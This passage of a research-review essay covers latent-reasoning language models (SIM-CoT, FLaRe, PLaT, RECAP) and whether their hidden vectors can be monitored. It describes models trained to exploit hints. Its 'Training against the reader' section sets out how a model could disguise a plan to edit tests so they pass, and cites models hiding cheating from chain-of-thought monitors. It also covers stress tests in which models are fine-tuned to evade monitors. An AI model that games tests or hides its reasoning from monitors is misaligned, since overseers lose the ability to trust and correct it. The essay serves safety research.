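Other designs use this idea. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a decoder to train a model that answers questions about images, and report that it runs 10.1 times faster than written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) supervises a looped model step by step, either through the model's own output layer or through a decoder like SIM-CoT's.

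### Does the answer follow the decoded steps?

SIM-CoT's decoder isn't given the question, which makes it harder for the decoder to solve the problem itself. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* also withholds the question, so that the vectors have to contain everything the explanation needs. But a decoder might still write "3 × 12 = 36" from a vector that contained only 3 and 12, by doing the multiplication itself. The reasoning model can also reread the question when it answers, and may ignore its vectors. *StepJEPA* (2026), which trains a similar decoder, includes a case in which the decoded reasoning arrived at 24 and the model answered 23.

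Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, measured how often a model's answer follows its vectors. They changed one number in a question, recorded the model's vectors, and inserted them into its run on the original question. If the changed question gave the shop four boxes of eggs instead of three, a model that relied on its vectors would answer the original question with 43 instead of 31. With written reasoning, the answer followed the inserted steps 97 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for CODI and 7 per cent for Coconut. They did not test SIM-CoT, so it is unclear how far a step decoder would raise these figures.

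Their own design, FLaRe, scored 37 to 40 per cent. One network compresses written solutions into sets of eight vectors. The reasoning model learns to produce these sets by gradually refining random noise, and a separate decoder can turn them back into written solutions. In a speed test, FLaRe kept 97 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning and took about a quarter of the time.

Many of FLaRe's failures came on questions it couldn't solve anyway. When it could solve both versions of a question, its answer followed the inserted vectors 91 per cent of the time after the first stage of training. A second stage, which trained it on its own successful attempts, raised its accuracy from 55.3 to 59.1 per cent, but its answers then followed the inserted vectors only 76 per cent of the time. Training for better answers may have made the model depend less on the reasoning that people can read.

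FLaRe also shows how decoded text can be better than the reasoning behind it. The decoded solutions reached the right answer on 62.6 per cent of questions, 3.5 points more than the model's own answers did. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder writes token by token and can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. The decoder has 3 billion parameters, while the model it reads has 1 billion. An auditor could therefore read a correct solution when the model's own answer was wrong.

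*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* independently tested SIM-CoT's decoder, with discouraging results. In the test, the user suggests an answer in the prompt, and a monitor has to detect whether the suggestion changed the model's answer. The researchers had trained the models to exploit such hints. When a model with written reasoning exploited a hint on a maths problem, its answer contradicted its last written step 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when it didn't. Accurate decoding might have exposed similar contradictions in SIM-CoT.

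But the decoded steps didn't improve monitoring. On a set of maths problems unlike those used in training, a monitor that read the decoded steps along with the answer scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that read only the answer scored 0.78, one that used the logit lens scored 0.79, and a probe on the model's activations scored 0.85. On common-sense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative fragment, beginning with "People", for every vector. The study covers only one small base model, but it suggests that a decoder trained to write plausible steps can omit information an auditor wants, even when the activations contain it.

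### Planning in vectors and writing on request

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, go further in separating reasoning from writing. Their system, PLaT, appeared in January 2026 and consists of two networks. A planner reads the question and produces a series of vectors, each computed from the question and the vectors before it. A decoder turns each vector into a segment of up to eight tokens, without seeing the question or the earlier text. The decoded text never goes back to the planner. Both networks learn from a single loss:

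L = −Σₖ Σⱼ log p_dec(yₖ,ⱼ | sₖ, yₖ,<ⱼ)

Here sₖ is the planner's k-th vector and yₖ,ⱼ is token j of the corresponding segment. The formula resembles SIM-CoT's first term, but PLaT's segments include the final answer. The decoder therefore has to get the answer from a vector, so PLaT's answers depend more closely on its vectors than SIM-CoT's answers do on theirs. However, the intermediate text may not show how the planner reached the answer. In the egg problem, the planner could work out 31 directly from the question and produce a vector that decodes to "3 × 12 = 36" only because training required it.

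Keeping the text out of the planner lets people read the plan without disturbing it, but it also means the text has no effect on the reasoning. If the decoder wrote 35 instead of 36, the planner would carry on as before. A single vector can also produce several different texts. When the researchers sampled ten segments from each vector, they got an average of 4.6 distinct ones, of which 4.3 were compatible with a reference solution. The experiment doesn't show which of these, if any, the planner was following. Wang and colleagues say they have not established causal faithfulness, and they caution against treating the decoded text as a verified explanation.

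PLaT is much less accurate than CODI or written reasoning when each gets one attempt per problem. With Llama 3.2 1B, it solved 36.2 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 54.6 per cent for CODI and 50.0 per cent for written reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 80.6 per cent at least once, compared with 72.4 per cent for CODI and 93.2 per cent for written reasoning. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the best version of PLaT solved 2.5 per cent in one attempt, compared with 16.2 per cent for written reasoning.

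The gain in speed is modest. With GPT-2, PLaT took 0.24 seconds per question, about the same as CODI and a third less than written reasoning. It is this fast only because it skips most of the intermediate text, so an auditor who wanted to read the whole plan would lose some of the gain.

### Training a model so that claims can be checked

In July 2026, Dingeto published RECAP, a method meant to let people check individual claims about an activation. It is a response to his audit of a public natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but very few of their specific claims noticeably affected that score.

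Since many of the details seemed to be missing from the activations, a better verbalizer could not have recovered them. Dingeto first tried training the target model so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This made matters worse, because it removed information that probes had previously been able to read. RECAP instead trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable:

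L = L_LM + w L_head(h, y)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, h is the activation at a chosen layer, and y is the facts. L_head is the error of small linear classifiers that predict y from h, and w is the weight on this error. In the main experiment, which used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the facts were which words from a fixed list had recently occurred in the text.

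Dingeto checked the result by fitting new probes instead of relying on the classifiers that had trained with the model. In one run with 512 words, the classifiers achieved a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, but the new probes could read nothing from the vectors. Giving rare words more weight solved the problem.

Keeping 64 words readable raised the new probes' score from about 0.8 to between 0.97 and 0.99. It increased the language-modelling loss by 0.010 nats (about 1 per cent more perplexity), which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (15 to 22 per cent more perplexity). Readability can evidently increase the loss substantially when a model has to keep many facts available in one vector.

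Descriptions improved too, but remained unreliable. When a newly trained verbalizer named words from the recent text, it was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP. Probes were more dependable. Dingeto replaced true claims with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, which removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for false claims. A probe still separated the true claims from the false ones with a score of 0.95. Without RECAP it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list.

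RECAP also shows only what an activation stores, not whether the model uses it. In one test, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour. A model could also do its important computation outside the activations that the probes measure. During training, researchers have to know the right value of y. That is easy for words in a text, but for a step of reasoning they would need a written solution, as in SIM-CoT, and for a hidden motive they would usually have no label. Dingeto tested only ordinary models, so the method's effect on continuous thoughts is unknown.

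### Training against the reader

SIM-CoT, PLaT and RECAP all train on text or facts that researchers have reason to think are correct. A developer could also reward a model when its vectors decode to something harmless. Suppose one of a coding model's vectors decodes as "edit the tests so that they pass". Penalising that output in training could stop the model from planning to cheat, or it could shift the vector just enough to decode as "fix the function" while leaving the rest of the computation the same.

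The reward may favour the second outcome. Suppose the model earns R for honest work and R + g for successful cheating, but loses P whenever the decoder reports a plan to cheat. Open cheating then earns R + g − P, while cheating that the decoder reads as harmless earns R + g. Increasing P makes open cheating less attractive, but disguised cheating still earns g more than honest work.

The evidence for this comes mainly from written reasoning. Dingeto cites research in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor led models to hide their cheating rather than stop. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites a similar finding that models can keep a strategy but conceal it from the text when training supervises their reasoning steps. Probes may be vulnerable too. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* lists as an open question whether vectors would still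 reveal a model's reliance on hints after reinforcement learning.

Vectors could be easier to disguise than text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model samples words, and training makes some of the texts it could already write more likely. But when the training signal passes back through a vector, it can adjust every number slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. Redwood Research considers this kind of training an especially likely way for representations to become hard to monitor. For a similar reason, its measure of opaque depth does not count text as readable if training has strongly optimised it to encode activations. A developer could not make a latent reasoning model transparent by passing its vectors through an autoencoder's descriptions between steps, even if the descriptions were fluent.

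Developers can partly defend against this by keeping one reader out of training and using it only for checks, as Dingeto did with his new probes. The protection weakens if they retrain the model after every failed check and stop once it passes. That process selects for models that pass the check, though much more slowly than training directly against the reader would.

### Keeping long reasoning in text

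A cap on opaque serial depth would avoid much of this problem, because a model would have to write down any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model with a written chain of thought had a depth above 34,000. If developers adopted that figure as a cap, the 60-layer model described earlier could run all its layers six times between tokens, but 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row would take about 150 times the permitted depth. A company can also calculate depth from a model's design before paying for a training run.

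Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) asks companies to report the depth of all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It does not propose a cap on depth. Companies would also publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, and regularly give outside experts their unredacted evidence on monitorability. Ideally, that evidence would include stress tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Researchers would first ask the model to evade the monitor, and later fine-tune it to do so.

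Evan Hubinger, a co-author of Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, prefers a standard for results. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, he proposes that companies agree to use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught by a monitor, even when researchers try hard to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. A company could therefore adopt neuralese if it could read the vectors well enough to meet this standard. Hubinger suggests starting with a joint statement or a transparency measure instead of a full ban.

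Some people who replied to his post favour a rule about architecture, either instead of this test or alongside it. By the time a company can run the test, it has paid for the model and has strong reasons to interpret the results generously. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers know to look for. And neuralese might make hidden reasoning grow faster over several generations of models without causing a sudden jump, so clear evidence could arrive after a company had committed to the design. The counter-argument in the thread is that getting a design withdrawn is easier once there is evidence of harm. Using both rules seems best, because a limit on depth is crude but can apply before a model is ready for the sabotage test, which measures the danger more directly.

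Support for such commitments comes mostly from safety researchers, though Constantin reports that OpenAI's Pachocki has also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. A cap could reduce performance, but on public evidence the main loss so far would be speed, because written reasoning is still more accurate than SIM-CoT or FLaRe in models with 3 billion parameters or more. Companies may have better results that they haven't published, though, and OpenAI presumably had a reason to use looping in Astra. The loss could also grow as the designs improve. A company that accepted a cap alone would be at a disadvantage to its competitors, which is why a shared commitment matters.

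Another objection is that nobody outside a company can see its architecture. Redwood Research replies that auditors may not need to. They could interview employees, who could also report false statements to them directly. Redwood also proposes comparing how fast a model's abilities without written reasoning grow with how fast its overall abilities grow. An unusually large increase in the former could alert auditors to a depth figure that was too low. These checks would make cheating riskier, but they depend on employees who know the design and are willing to talk about it.

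The measure would also need work before it could support a binding limit. It gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long chains of operations that each take very little compute, which Redwood Research regards as a flaw in the definition. It also barely distinguishes deeply recurrent agents that exchange text from those that exchange vectors. Even a cap based on a perfect measure of depth would not limit how much reasoning a model learns to fit into each pass, so developers who accepted one would still need ways to read activations.
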